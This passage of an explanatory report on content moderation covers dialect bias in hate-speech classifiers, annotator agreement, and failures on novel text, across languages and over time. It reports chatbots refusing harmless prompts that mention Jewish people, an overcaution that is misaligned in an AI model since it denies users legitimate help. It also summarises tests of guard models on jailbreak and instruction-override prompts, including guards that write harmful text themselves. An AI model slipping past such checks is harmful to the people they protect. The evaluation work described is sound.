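Dialect can have the same effect in a text that names no group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues estimated the dialect of tweets in two large datasets, using a model built from tweet locations and census data. Tweets that looked like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one dataset (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). A classifier trained on the first dataset wrongly labelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher on African American English (94%, compared with 88% on white-aligned English),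 so a company that checked only accuracy would have concluded that it worked better for Black users.

Some of this bias came from the annotators, the people who label the examples. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers, three-quarters of them white, whether tweets could offend anyone. Without further information, the workers said yes for 42.5% of the tweets in African American English. The figure was 33% when the instructions gave the dialect and 30% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. The lower figures may partly reflect some workers' wish to avoid seeming prejudiced. In a 2022 study that Sabadin and colleagues summarise, Sap and others found that annotators who held more racist beliefs judged anti-Black remarks more leniently and African American English more harshly.

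More recent tests show similar patterns. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as standard American English, and an average "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. On one set of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385. The study ran its tests in 2024, before OpenAI replaced its model, so the results don't describe every company's current service.

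The same concern applies to guard models, but the evidence is harder to interpret. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guard models on web sentences that mention transgender or cisgender people. They also tested a blocklist of sexual words that developers have used to clean training data.

| System | Flagged, transgender mentions | Flagged, cisgender mentions |
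|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of sexual words | 77% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38% | 22% |
| MD-Judge | 48% | 33% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 44% |

All these sentences had already triggered at least one filter, so the rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary text. The blocklist row suggests that part of the gap may exist because the sentences about transgender people contained sexual vocabulary more often. Still, two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91% of what the guard models flagged.

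Chatbots that refuse requests can make the same mistake. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and the related Llama-3-8B refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity." Bias against dialect may begin before anyone trains a classifier. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises work by Deas and others, who found that automated filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from the text used to build language models. African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections.

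### Rules, opinions and majority votes

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of labelling text. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful asks annotators for their own opinions and treats disagreement as part of the result. A company that wants to enforce a policy asks annotators to apply written guidelines, whatever they personally think. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. The paper argues that the labels in most datasets mix a vague rule with personal opinion, so they don't represent either a policy or the views of a population.

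Builders usually collect several labels for each text and keep the majority label. Suppose five annotators read "You'll be sorry you came to this school," and three call it a threat while two call it sulking. The majority label is 1, the same as for a death threat that all five recognised, and training pushes both scores towards 1. If the builder instead sets the label y to 0.6, the share of annotators who called it a threat, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the score is 0.6. The score then indicates that people disagree about the comment, and a platform could send it to a reviewer.

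Majority voting also systematically removes some people's views. If one annotator in five belongs to the group a remark targets, and is the only one who recognises the insult, the final label will be "harmless" every time. Keeping individual labels can help even when the system must return a single answer. Röttger and colleagues cite work on abuse detection in which models trained to predict each annotator's label predicted the combined label better than models trained only on the combined label.

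Most datasets also don't include the reason for each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each text. These records would help when a policy changes. For example, after Meta dropped its rule against saying "I don't like" about a protected group, someone with these records could find the labels that depended on the rule without having to reread the examples.

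### Measuring agreement with kappa

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. It is misleading when harmful text is rare. Suppose Ana and Ben each read 1,000 messages and mark 2% of them harmful, but agree on only half of those:

| | Ben: harmful | Ben: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: harmful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ana: harmless | 10 | 970 | 980 |
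| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 messages, or 98%, almost entirely because most messages are obviously harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.98, and p_e is the agreement expected if Ana and Ben had each marked 2% of messages as harmful at random. Both would mark a message harmful 0.02 × 0.02 of the time and harmless 0.98 × 0.98 of the time, so p_e is 0.0004 + 0.9604 = 0.9608. Kappa is therefore 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If Ben had marked every message harmless without reading it, he would still have agreed with Ana 98% of the time, but kappa would be 0.

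Kappa depends on how common harmful text is. If Ana and Ben had each marked half the messages harmful and still agreed on 98%, kappa would be 0.96. So a high kappa on a dataset that builders filled with abuse doesn't guarantee a high kappa on ordinary messages.

Published kappas are often close to the 0.49 in the example. Sap and colleagues' crowd workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone, with a kappa of 0.48. The two annotators in Stranisci and colleagues' study agreed on 85% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.46.

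### What disagreement does to accuracy figures

If we treat Ana's labels as the correct answers and Ben as the classifier, he finds 10 of her 20 harmful messages, and 10 of the 20 he flags are ones she marked. His recall, precision and F1 are all 50%, although he may be just as careful as she is. A classifier that judged messages exactly as Ben does would get the same low scores, and improving its judgment would not necessarily raise them.

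A classifier's measured accuracy is limited by how consistent the test labels are. This limit can be higher than the rate at which two annotators agree, because a majority vote of several annotators is usually more consistent than any one of them, and a classifier can learn to predict that vote. But a classifier that exceeds the limit has probably learned something other than the labelling policy, such as who wrote each tweet.

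Labels are inconsistent partly because annotators are careless and partly because they disagree about what should count as harmful. Chance and colleagues asked 21 people from the targeted communities to label 300 posts containing slurs that some members of those communities have reclaimed as friendly or proud terms. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for more than two annotators and, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the slur against gay people and 0.06 for the slur against Black people. In interviews, annotators connected their judgements to their own experiences with the words. The group was small and recruited through networks for people who work in AI, so the exact values may not hold elsewhere. Still, the low agreement shows that hiring annotators from the affected group doesn't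 by itself produce one correct answer.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared the majority labels from this dataset with the classifications of four moderation models and four general language models. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. WildGuard, a moderation model designed for requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use. The models did best on the slur against women and worst on the slur against Black people. The annotators' agreement with one another followed the same order, so unreliable labels may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Random errors in the labels would pull kappa towards zero, but almost every model's kappa was below zero for the slur against Black people.

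Disagreement among annotators also does not explain most of the errors that classifiers make now. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online safety company, compared five open systems with individual native-speaking annotators instead of with a perfect score. The test sentences were in 11 languages and included harmless sentences that look like hateful ones. The systems were reliably worse than the annotators in 51 of the 55 system-language combinations.

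Better guidelines can also raise the limit, according to an experiment by Röttger and colleagues. They divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave each group the same 200 tweets. Kappa here is Fleiss' version, which allows for many annotators.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
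| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Annotators given the short definition agreed no more than those asked for their opinions, so a sentence or two of policy isn't enough. Those given the detailed guidelines agreed much more. The annotators in Chance and colleagues' study had no training, and might also have agreed much more if they had worked from similar guidelines.

Good guidelines take work to write and time to learn, though, and they still won't cover every unusual text. Agreement among annotators also doesn't show that a rule is good, since they can apply a bad rule consistently. If the people who write the guidelines leave out the groups most affected, higher agreement may hide those groups' objections. Some texts also lack the information needed to apply a rule. A platform could allow a reclaimed slur only when a member of the group uses it, but an annotator who sees the post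 without knowing who wrote it would have to guess.

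## Accuracy on known and on novel text

A classifier trained on carefully labeled text can still fail on text unlike any of its training examples. Matching against stored copies catches only near-copies of known text, while a trained classifier also works on new text that shares enough of the features it has learned.

A classifier is most likely to miss new slang when the rest of the sentence is mild. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an encoder has learned to measure talk of shutting people out (weight 1.2) and the names of groups that people often attack (weight 1.0), with b at −2.5. "No immigrants at our table" might measure 1.5 for exclusion and 2.0 for the group name, which gives a total of 1.3 and a score of 0.79. "No lamplighters at our table", the invented insult to pupils from abroad, also measures 1.5 for exclusion, but only 0.2 for the group name, because "lamplighters" in the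 encoder's training text always meant people who light lamps. Its total is −0.5 and its score is 0.38, below a threshold of 0.5. "Throw the lamplighters out of our school" might measure 2.5 for exclusion and score 0.67, so the system would flag it.

Classifiers can also carry over misleading cues from their training data, such as the word "football" in the Waseem and Hovy tweets. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) summarises research on moving classifiers between platforms. A model that relies on particular slurs or names of minorities can miss hate that people on another platform express differently. Encoders also tend to separate explicit hate well but place implicit hate among harmless text.

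### What can be new about a text

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Unalive" in place of "kill" |
| Topic | Abuse about a vaccine, when the training examples were about football |
| Target group | Insults against a group that no training example mentions |
| Platform | Pupils' homework, when the training examples were tweets |
| Language | Sinhala, when the training examples were in English |
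| Period | An old word that has recently become an insult |

A text can be new in several of these ways at once, and tests rarely isolate one. For example, a dataset from another platform usually also covers other topics and years.

A classifier can also score lower on a new test whose texts are no harder to judge, because the people who labelled it used a different definition of harm or because harmful text makes up a different share of it. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko that separates differences in topic from differences in what each dataset counts as abuse. More training examples on a new topic can correct for a difference in topic, but if two datasets define abuse differently, no classifier can match both sets of labels with the same verdicts.

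### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports one of the largest drops on new material. Young tested ten freely available guard models on 1,445 prompts. Published collections supplied 1,300 of these, including 800 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 500 harmless ones from ordinary conversations. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, 135 of them harmful and 10 harmless. About half of the new prompts presented a harmful request as research (47) or as business (28). The rest included social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), attempts to override instructions, borderline cases, mental-health crises and direct requests for dangerous help. Annotators agreed closely on the labels (kappa = 0.89).

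Each model received each prompt once, and a program read the verdict from the reply. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell 57.2 points, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young argues that guard models should be judged mainly on how well they generalise, and that this Granite model may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely.

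Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison, because it depends on the mix of prompts:

accuracy = share harmful × recall + share harmless × specificity

Harmful prompts made up 62% of the public set and 93% of the new one. Over both sets together, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 21.8% of harmful prompts and passed 97.3% of harmless ones. If those rates held on each set, its accuracy would be 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones, close to the measured 51.1% and 24.8%. Nearly all of its 26-point drop therefore comes from the new set's smaller share of harmless prompts, which the model almost always classified correctly.

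Recall is the fairer comparison. The paper's totals give it only as a range, because Young does not report separate results for the ten new harmless prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
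| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

After this correction, Qwen3Guard still does much worse on the new harmful prompts, missing about two in three of them compared with about one in ten of the public ones. Granite 3.2 caught only half of the harmful prompts in each set, so its results look steady, as do those of the larger Llama Guard 3, which caught about a fifth in each. The case for choosing Granite 3.2 is weak because Granite 3.3 caught about as many of the new harmful prompts and far more of the public ones, and it handled 88% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 66% for Granite 3.2.

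Some errors occurred because the guard model answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Granite 3.2 did this in 11.1% of its responses and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model in 13.6%. This is arguably worse than a misclassification for a system that relies on the guard, since the guard itself may write the harmful text.

### Novelty or difficulty

Young's new prompts were also subtler than most of the public ones. The ten models' average error rate was 96.8% for requests in a business setting and 76.6% for those presented as research. It was between 8.9% and 27.8% for the categories of JailbreakBench, a published benchmark whose harmful prompts are mostly direct requests. Yet two public collections of jailbreaks had error rates of 55% and 57%, even though their prompts had been on the internet for a year or more.

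Some of the errors may also come from differences in policy, as with the public labels that Ovalle and colleagues checked. A guard model's policy may, for example, have no rule about corporate espionage. Young acknowledges that an author who writes test prompts may favour styles likely to succeed. The new set's small size matters less, because its margin of error, which Young puts at about 8 points, is far too small to explain a 57-point drop.

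Young suggests another possible cause, benchmark contamination, in which a model's training data included the test texts or close copies of them. A contaminated model can score well by memorizing the answers. The study did not search any training data, and Young says that the results can't prove contamination. A model trained on many jailbreaks of the same style would show the same pattern even if its training data included none of the test prompts.

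Checking for contamination directly requires a model whose training data is public. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) checked OLMo, an open language model, for contamination from three hate-speech datasets, Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain. They searched OLMo's main training collection for each test text, or any run of 13 words from it, and found 56% of the Davidson texts, 60% of HatEval's and 34% of HateXplain's. Finding a text among web pages doesn't mean that the model saw its label, though. In the smaller datasets that OLMo's developers used to teach it to follow instructions, the overlap was under 1%, mostly in exercises that did include the label. OLMo was not consistently more accurate on the texts they found.

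The same team then removed every match from a fourth dataset, ToxiGen, and tested OLMo on the 880 texts that remained. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo reached 0.870 on the cleaned texts, compared with an average of 0.873 on the three datasets with heavy overlap. The model could therefore judge unfamiliar texts about as well as ones it might have seen, but the comparison doesn't measure the effect of contamination because ToxiGen may be easier or harder than the other datasets.

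A detector's score can collapse on new prompts for reasons other than memorisation. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a detector with an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, and an F1 of 0.000 on 200 prompts published after the detector's release. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation. But the detector's task is to find prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions), and many of the 200 prompts are plain requests for something harmful, so letting them through may have been correct. The 200 prompts also come from JailbreakBench, which Young counted as public material. Whether a prompt is novel depends on when a given model was trained and on what data.

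A researcher would need four groups of prompts to separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty, with the same share of harmful prompts in each: published and direct, published and subtle, new and direct, and new and subtle. Suppose a model catches 90% of the harmful prompts in the published direct group, 88% in the new direct group and 35% in the new subtle group. Novelty lowers the catch rate by 2 points, and subtlety lowers it by another 53. Young's harmful new prompts included only about 20 direct ones, too few to make this comparison well. A stricter design pairs each request in familiar wording with the same request in new wording, so that only the wording differs.

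### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Hate-speech researchers have long tested classifiers on datasets they weren't trained on. Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT, a small and widely used encoder, on each of their three main datasets and tested it on the other two. For comparison, without training it on any of the datasets, they asked the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 whether each text was hateful. The figures are AUCs.

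| BERT's training data | Test data | BERT | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | HatEval | 0.704 | 0.799 |
| Davidson | HateXplain | 0.690 | 0.877 |
| HatEval | Davidson | 0.703 | 0.945 |
| HatEval | HateXplain | 0.669 | 0.877 |
| HateXplain | Davidson | 0.612 | 0.945 |
| HateXplain | HatEval | 0.655 | 0.799 |

BERT's AUC averaged 0.672. After the team trained it further on 2,000 labelled examples from the dataset under test, the average rose to 0.891, so the encoder was capable of the task, but what it had learned from the other dataset was of little use. A different threshold would not have raised the AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank the texts.

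BERT's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. Shubeli and colleagues retrained the model on texts from the new dataset that it had classified with at least 85% confidence, using its predictions as the labels. The average AUC fell to 0.647.

Llama 3 averaged 0.874, which suggests that much of BERT's drop in performance comes from narrow training and that a model with broad knowledge of language avoids it. Llama 3's training data is not public, however, and may have included these datasets. On ToxiGen, Llama 3 scored 0.915, while the three BERT models scored 0.559, 0.597 and 0.739.

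Text can also differ between parts of the same dataset. HatEval has separate training and test tweets, and tweets containing certain hashtags and terms are hateful at different rates in the two parts. BERT models trained on Llama 3's labels and 2,000 human labels, all for tweets from the training part, reached an AUC of about 0.87 on other tweets from that part. The same method reached only 0.66 and 0.68 on the official test tweets. A score on randomly held-out examples can therefore greatly overstate performance on other text, even when that text comes from the same project and platform and covers the same subjects.

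Some of the losses between datasets occur because the datasets define hate differently. HatEval covers only hate against women and immigrants. In the version of the Davidson dataset that Shubeli and colleagues used, 70% of the "hate" examples are tweets that most annotators had called offensive rather than hateful.

Ren and colleagues tried to measure how much of a drop in performance comes from a change of dataset and how much from a change of language. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, a set of English tweets, then tested it on MLMA, which has posts in English, French and Arabic. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive text. The score was 0.795 on OLID, and on MLMA it was 0.431 for English, 0.366 for French and 0.254 for Arabic. They attribute 0.364 of each drop to the change of dataset, and the further 0.065 for French and 0.177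 for Arabic to the change of language.

The large drop within English is hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues counted every MLMA post as offensive unless its only label was "normal", which made 88% of the English posts offensive. In OLID, inoffensive tweets outnumber offensive ones by about two to one. A program that labelled every English MLMA post offensive would get a macro-F1 of 0.47, better than the trained model. The datasets also differ in content. MLMA's creators searched for words about identity, and many of its posts are indirectly discriminatory but contain no swearing, while OLID's labels emphasise profanity and direct insults. The model may have been detecting swearing, when MLMA's "offensive" category was much broader.

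It is also uncertain how much of the difference in scores comes from the dataset and how much from the language, because the share of inoffensive posts rises from 12% in English to 20% in French and 27% in Arabic. A program that flags nothing would score 0.21 in Arabic, and the model's score is close to that, so it probably flagged very few Arabic posts.

How much accuracy a classifier loses on a new dataset depends heavily on which datasets it is trained and tested on. Ren and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Swamy and others in which macro-F1 fell by 2 to 30 points among four English datasets. In *PersonaHate* (2026), an encoder trained on synthetic hate speech got an F1 of 71 on HateXplain and 90 on HateBenchSet. HateBenchSet is also machine-written, which may explain the higher score. A good result on one new dataset is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work on another.

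### New languages

In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained Llama 3 on hate speech in one language at a time and tested each version on 14 languages. Macro-F1 ranged from 75 to 96 when the training and test languages were the same. The English version scored 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German. The Urdu version scored 85 on Hindi, as high as the version trained on Hindi, but the Chinese version scored only 38 on Arabic. Half of the posts in the Arabic test set were hateful, so giving every post the same label would have scored 33.

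Similarity between the languages predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.46, followed by overlap between the collection periods, at 0.35. Neither explains much of the variation. Each language also had its own dataset, with its own rules and topics, so the scores mix the effects that Ren and colleagues tried to separate.

Individual examples show what did and didn't carry over between languages. A classifier trained on Persian recognised a French post that combined a death wish with a racial insult. The Spanish classifier caught open abuse of feminists in Chinese, but missed a remark that used an old story about an emperor's ruin to discredit women. The Urdu classifier missed sarcasm in Bengali that the Bengali classifier caught. These are selected examples rather than counts, but they are consistent with the idea that threats and open insults have features that many languages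 share, while a historical allusion may appear in no training example outside its own culture.

A classifier can also fail in a new language because its threshold no longer fits, even if it still ranks texts well. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied classifiers that use a chatbot's activations. Like Mohammad and Bayazıt, they found a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, but they used a single layer and prompts in ten well-resourced languages, such as English and Chinese. A prompt's score is how far its activation vector extends along that direction. They kept the direction fixed and tested it on prompts translated into 13 other languages. Even in the six with the least text online, including Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba, the AUC was well above chance, and for most languages it was above 0.85.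 The chatbots themselves were much worse at acting on the same information. Three of them refused an average of 88% of harmful prompts in the well-resourced languages, but only 44% in the six low-resource ones.

The scores had shifted downwards. Suppose harmful prompts in English score around 6 and harmless ones around 1, so the developer sets the threshold at 3.5. If the same prompts in Sinhala score around 3 and −1, the classifier still scores nearly every harmful prompt above every harmless one, but it flags almost none of the harmful ones. A threshold of 1 would fix this. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold. BERT's failure on new datasets was much harder to repair because the scores were in the wrong order.

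The method also worked on two other prompt collections, MultiJail and IndoSafety, though how well depended on the chatbot. The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, for which chance is 0.5. With Google's Gemma 2, the best version reached 0.93 on MultiJail and 0.90 on IndoSafety. With Llama 3.1, a related classifier that used several directions reached only 0.65 and 0.56, and a single calibration example raised these to 0.77 and 0.71. Llama's settings also transferred poorly between languages. Its average F1 was 0.80 when the extra examples came from the language under test and 0.63 when they came from a different low-resource language.

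### Slang, coded terms and the passage of time

Language keeps changing after a classifier's training data is collected. "Gammon" was a word for ham before it became a British political insult, and some existing terms for Asian people became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic. The targets of abuse also change. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) notes that fixed word lists become less effective over time and may not suit communities that were missing from the data used to build them. A classifier whose hateful training examples mostly target one group can also miss abuse of other groups.

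People sometimes use substitute words, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide", often because they expect a platform to suppress the usual word. A filter that looks for "kill" will miss "unalive", and an encoder that hasn't trained on examples of the word may split it into unhelpful pieces, as with "k1ll".

Some people change their wording to avoid being flagged, a practice that Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) studied on TikTok in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*. *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (University of Illinois, 2024), an interview about research on TikTok, reports that people of all backgrounds censor their own words and that marginalised groups fear suppression most. A substitute spelling is therefore weak evidence of harm, and a classifier that treats it as a warning sign may flag people discussing their own lives.

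Blocking each new term as it appears has limits. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which a platform bans a term, users adopt a variant, and the platform bans that too. Some communities then switch to an ordinary word, which the platform can't ban without removing many harmless posts.

It is hard to show how quickly classifiers get worse over time. *HALTT* (2026) cites studies from 2020 and 2022 that found sharp drops in performance on text from well outside the training period. In *DriftGuard* by Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), a toxicity model without updates caught 85% of toxic comments from a later period of the same collection. A model applied to a different dataset, DynaHate, caught 71%. DynaHate contains examples that people wrote to fool classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show that changing datasets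 generally reduces detection more than the passage of time does.

Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. For hateful posts, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and most other models' scores also fell. The team argues that models rely on older word associations and miss newer ones.

The figures themselves give a simpler explanation. One small model in the test, FLAN-T5-small, labelled every post harmless, and its F1 for harmless posts reveals how many there were. By that calculation, the hateful share fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. When hateful posts become rarer, precision falls even if the classifier makes the same judgements, and F1 falls with it. Working backwards from GPT-4o's two F1 scores for each year gives these rates:

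| GPT-4o | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Share of posts that were hateful | 50% | 29% |
| Recall | 81% | 81% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 36% |

GPT-4o did not miss a larger share of hateful posts in 2022. It made somewhat more false alarms, but most of the drop in F1 comes from the changed mix of hateful and non-hateful posts. The same calculation for mT0-large, which the paper uses to illustrate the decline, gives a recall of about 49% in both years. Classifiers may still get worse as language changes. Where the paper dates a model's training data, the date is September 2021 or later, so the models could have learned most of the language in the test. A classifier trained in 2017 and never updated might have done much worse.

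The team's second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of new words. It used 341 pairs of sentences that differ in one word. One version has an ordinary word and the other has a new word with the same meaning, so both should get the same label. The new words date from 2020 to 2023 and include "doomscrolling". GPT-4o labeled the two versions differently in 9.4% of pairs and GPT-3.5 in 14.9%. Six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. Perspective did so in only 2.9% and had the best macro-F1. OpenAI's older moderation model never did, but only because it gave every sentence the same label.

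These pairs hold topic, target and difficulty nearly constant, which Young's prompts don't. But only about 6% of the sentences were hateful, so most changed verdicts concern harmless text, and the test provides little evidence of how often a new word causes the model to miss hate. The test also lacked a comparison with familiar synonyms. If replacing "sofa" with "couch" changed 5% of GPT-4o's verdicts, then about half of the 9.4% would reflect general instability rather than novelty.

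Standard benchmarks don't show which model handles such changes best. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked their models on four established hate-speech tests and compared these rankings with those from both experiments. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and none was clearly different from zero.

Examples from the people who will use a system may be a better guide. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* tested a word list built from the language that adolescents use about suicide on 171,468 labelled phone entries, such as messages and web searches. The list was better at finding suicide-related text than word lists not designed for young people or large language models given a few examples. A word list is the crudest method for handling unfamiliar text, but the researchers had collected the relevant vocabulary in advance.

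## Text whose harm depends on context

Collecting new vocabulary helps a classifier with unfamiliar words but not with a sentence like "I know which bus you take home", where every word is familiar and the harm depends on the sender.

### Where the missing information lies

| Location of the information | Text | What decides whether it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Implied in the sentence | "She's very well spoken for someone from that estate" | The compliment implies that people from the estate usually aren't |
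| Preceding messages | "Keep the hell out" | It is hostile to a newcomer, but not if somebody has just asked for the title of a film |
| Who is speaking to whom | "I'll be waiting outside at six" | The sender may be a taxi driver or a former partner |
| Rules of the community | "You play like my grandmother" | A chat about competitive gaming may allow it, while a children's chess club may not |
| Knowledge of the world | A surname inside three pairs of brackets | Antisemites use the brackets to mark people as Jewish |

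The film title example comes from *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021). A model that knows enough about people and symbols could interpret the remark about the estate and the brackets from the text alone. A platform can supply the previous messages and its own rules, but it often has no record of how two people know each other.

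### The limit for a classifier that sees only the text

Suppose people send the sentence "I can't do this any more" 1,000 times. In 970 cases the writer means homework, a job or a diet, and in 30 the writer is in danger. A classifier that receives only the sentence gives it the same score every time, so the system either flags all 1,000 messages and raises 970 false alarms, or flags none and misses all 30 people in danger. The next section covers indirect statements of suicidal thoughts.

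Now let p be the share of a sentence's uses that are harmful. Always flagging the sentence is wrong in a share 1 − p of cases, and never flagging it is wrong in a share p. Flagging it at random gives an error rate somewhere between the two. The best text-only decision therefore has an error rate of

min(p, 1 − p)

Here p is 0.03, so the lowest possible error rate is 3%, which a classifier can reach only by flagging nobody. Neither more training examples nor a larger model can lower this rate. The limit is easy to overlook in overall accuracy figures because p is close to 0 or 1 for most texts, such as "thanks for the recipe" or an explicit death threat.

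The costs of the two errors matter here too. If C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP per message and not flagging has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/21, or 0.048, and the system should let the sentence pass. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the cutoff is 1/51, or 0.020, and the system should flag it. This ratio determines which mistake the system makes, but it doesn't help the system separate the 30 people from the other 970.

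Context can help a classifier identify writers who are in danger. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 messages follow one in which the writer mentioned feeling hopeless, and 24 of those 40 writers are in danger. A system that flags only these 40 messages finds 24 people in danger, misses 6, and raises 16 false alarms. It makes 22 errors, while a system that flags nothing makes 30 and finds no one.

Extra context can make a classifier's decisions worse, because the classifier has to learn from examples which parts of the context matter, and it can learn this badly. In theory, the best possible decision rule would never do worse with extra context, because it could ignore it.

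### Harm implied within a sentence

In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) built a test of implied hate from tweets by US hate groups. They removed tweets that contained listed slurs or that an older classifier flagged as offensive, then asked three crowd workers to label each of the rest. One hateful tweet reads "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". The irony implies that Disney hires only foreigners, and ElSherief and colleagues take "foreigners" to mean people who aren't white, partly because a hate group posted the tweet. From another account, the same words might be an ordinary complaint about outsourcing.

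Perspective got an F1 of 55 out of 100 on this test. BERT, trained on some of the tweets, got 69, or 70 with extra training examples made by translating tweets into Russian and back. The best model missed only 5.5% of the veiled threats, but 30% of the tweets that cast white people as the real victims of racism and 36% of those that incited violence, often by celebrating a hateful movement.

The team then read 100 of the tweets that the model had missed and sorted them by what made them difficult, counting some under more than one heading. In 25, the harm lay in how the tweet presented a person or group, as in a headline that mentions only that three convicted men were Muslims. Nineteen depended on an implied link between two statements, as in "I like him and he's white". Idioms accounted for 17, coded symbols for 15, irony for 15, common-sense knowledge for 11 and metaphor for 7. Giving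 BERT information from two public databases about the people and things in each tweet did not help.

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, tried to generate the missing training examples with GPT-3. It wrote 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them meant to be harmful, and 98.2% contained no slurs or swear words. HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, had an AUC of 0.57 on a human-checked sample of these statements, barely better than chance. Training on ToxiGen raised its AUC to 0.96. On the human-written tweets from *Latent Hatred*, the same training raised it only from 0.60 to 0.67, so HateBERT seems to have learned mainly how GPT-3 expresses prejudice. The labels were also imperfect, because they recorded what the team had asked GPT-3 to write. In a small check, people agreed with the "toxic" label for only about two-thirds of the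 statements that GPT-3 wrote in the standard way.

Large language models recognise much more implied hate. In tests by Shubeli and colleagues, for example, Llama 3 reached an AUC of 0.915 on ToxiGen. The advantage is less clear on the tweets from hate groups. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) compares three ways of classifying these tweets, using macro-F1 scores.

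| System | Hateful or not | Which of six types of implied hate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked directly | 0.70 | 0.26 |
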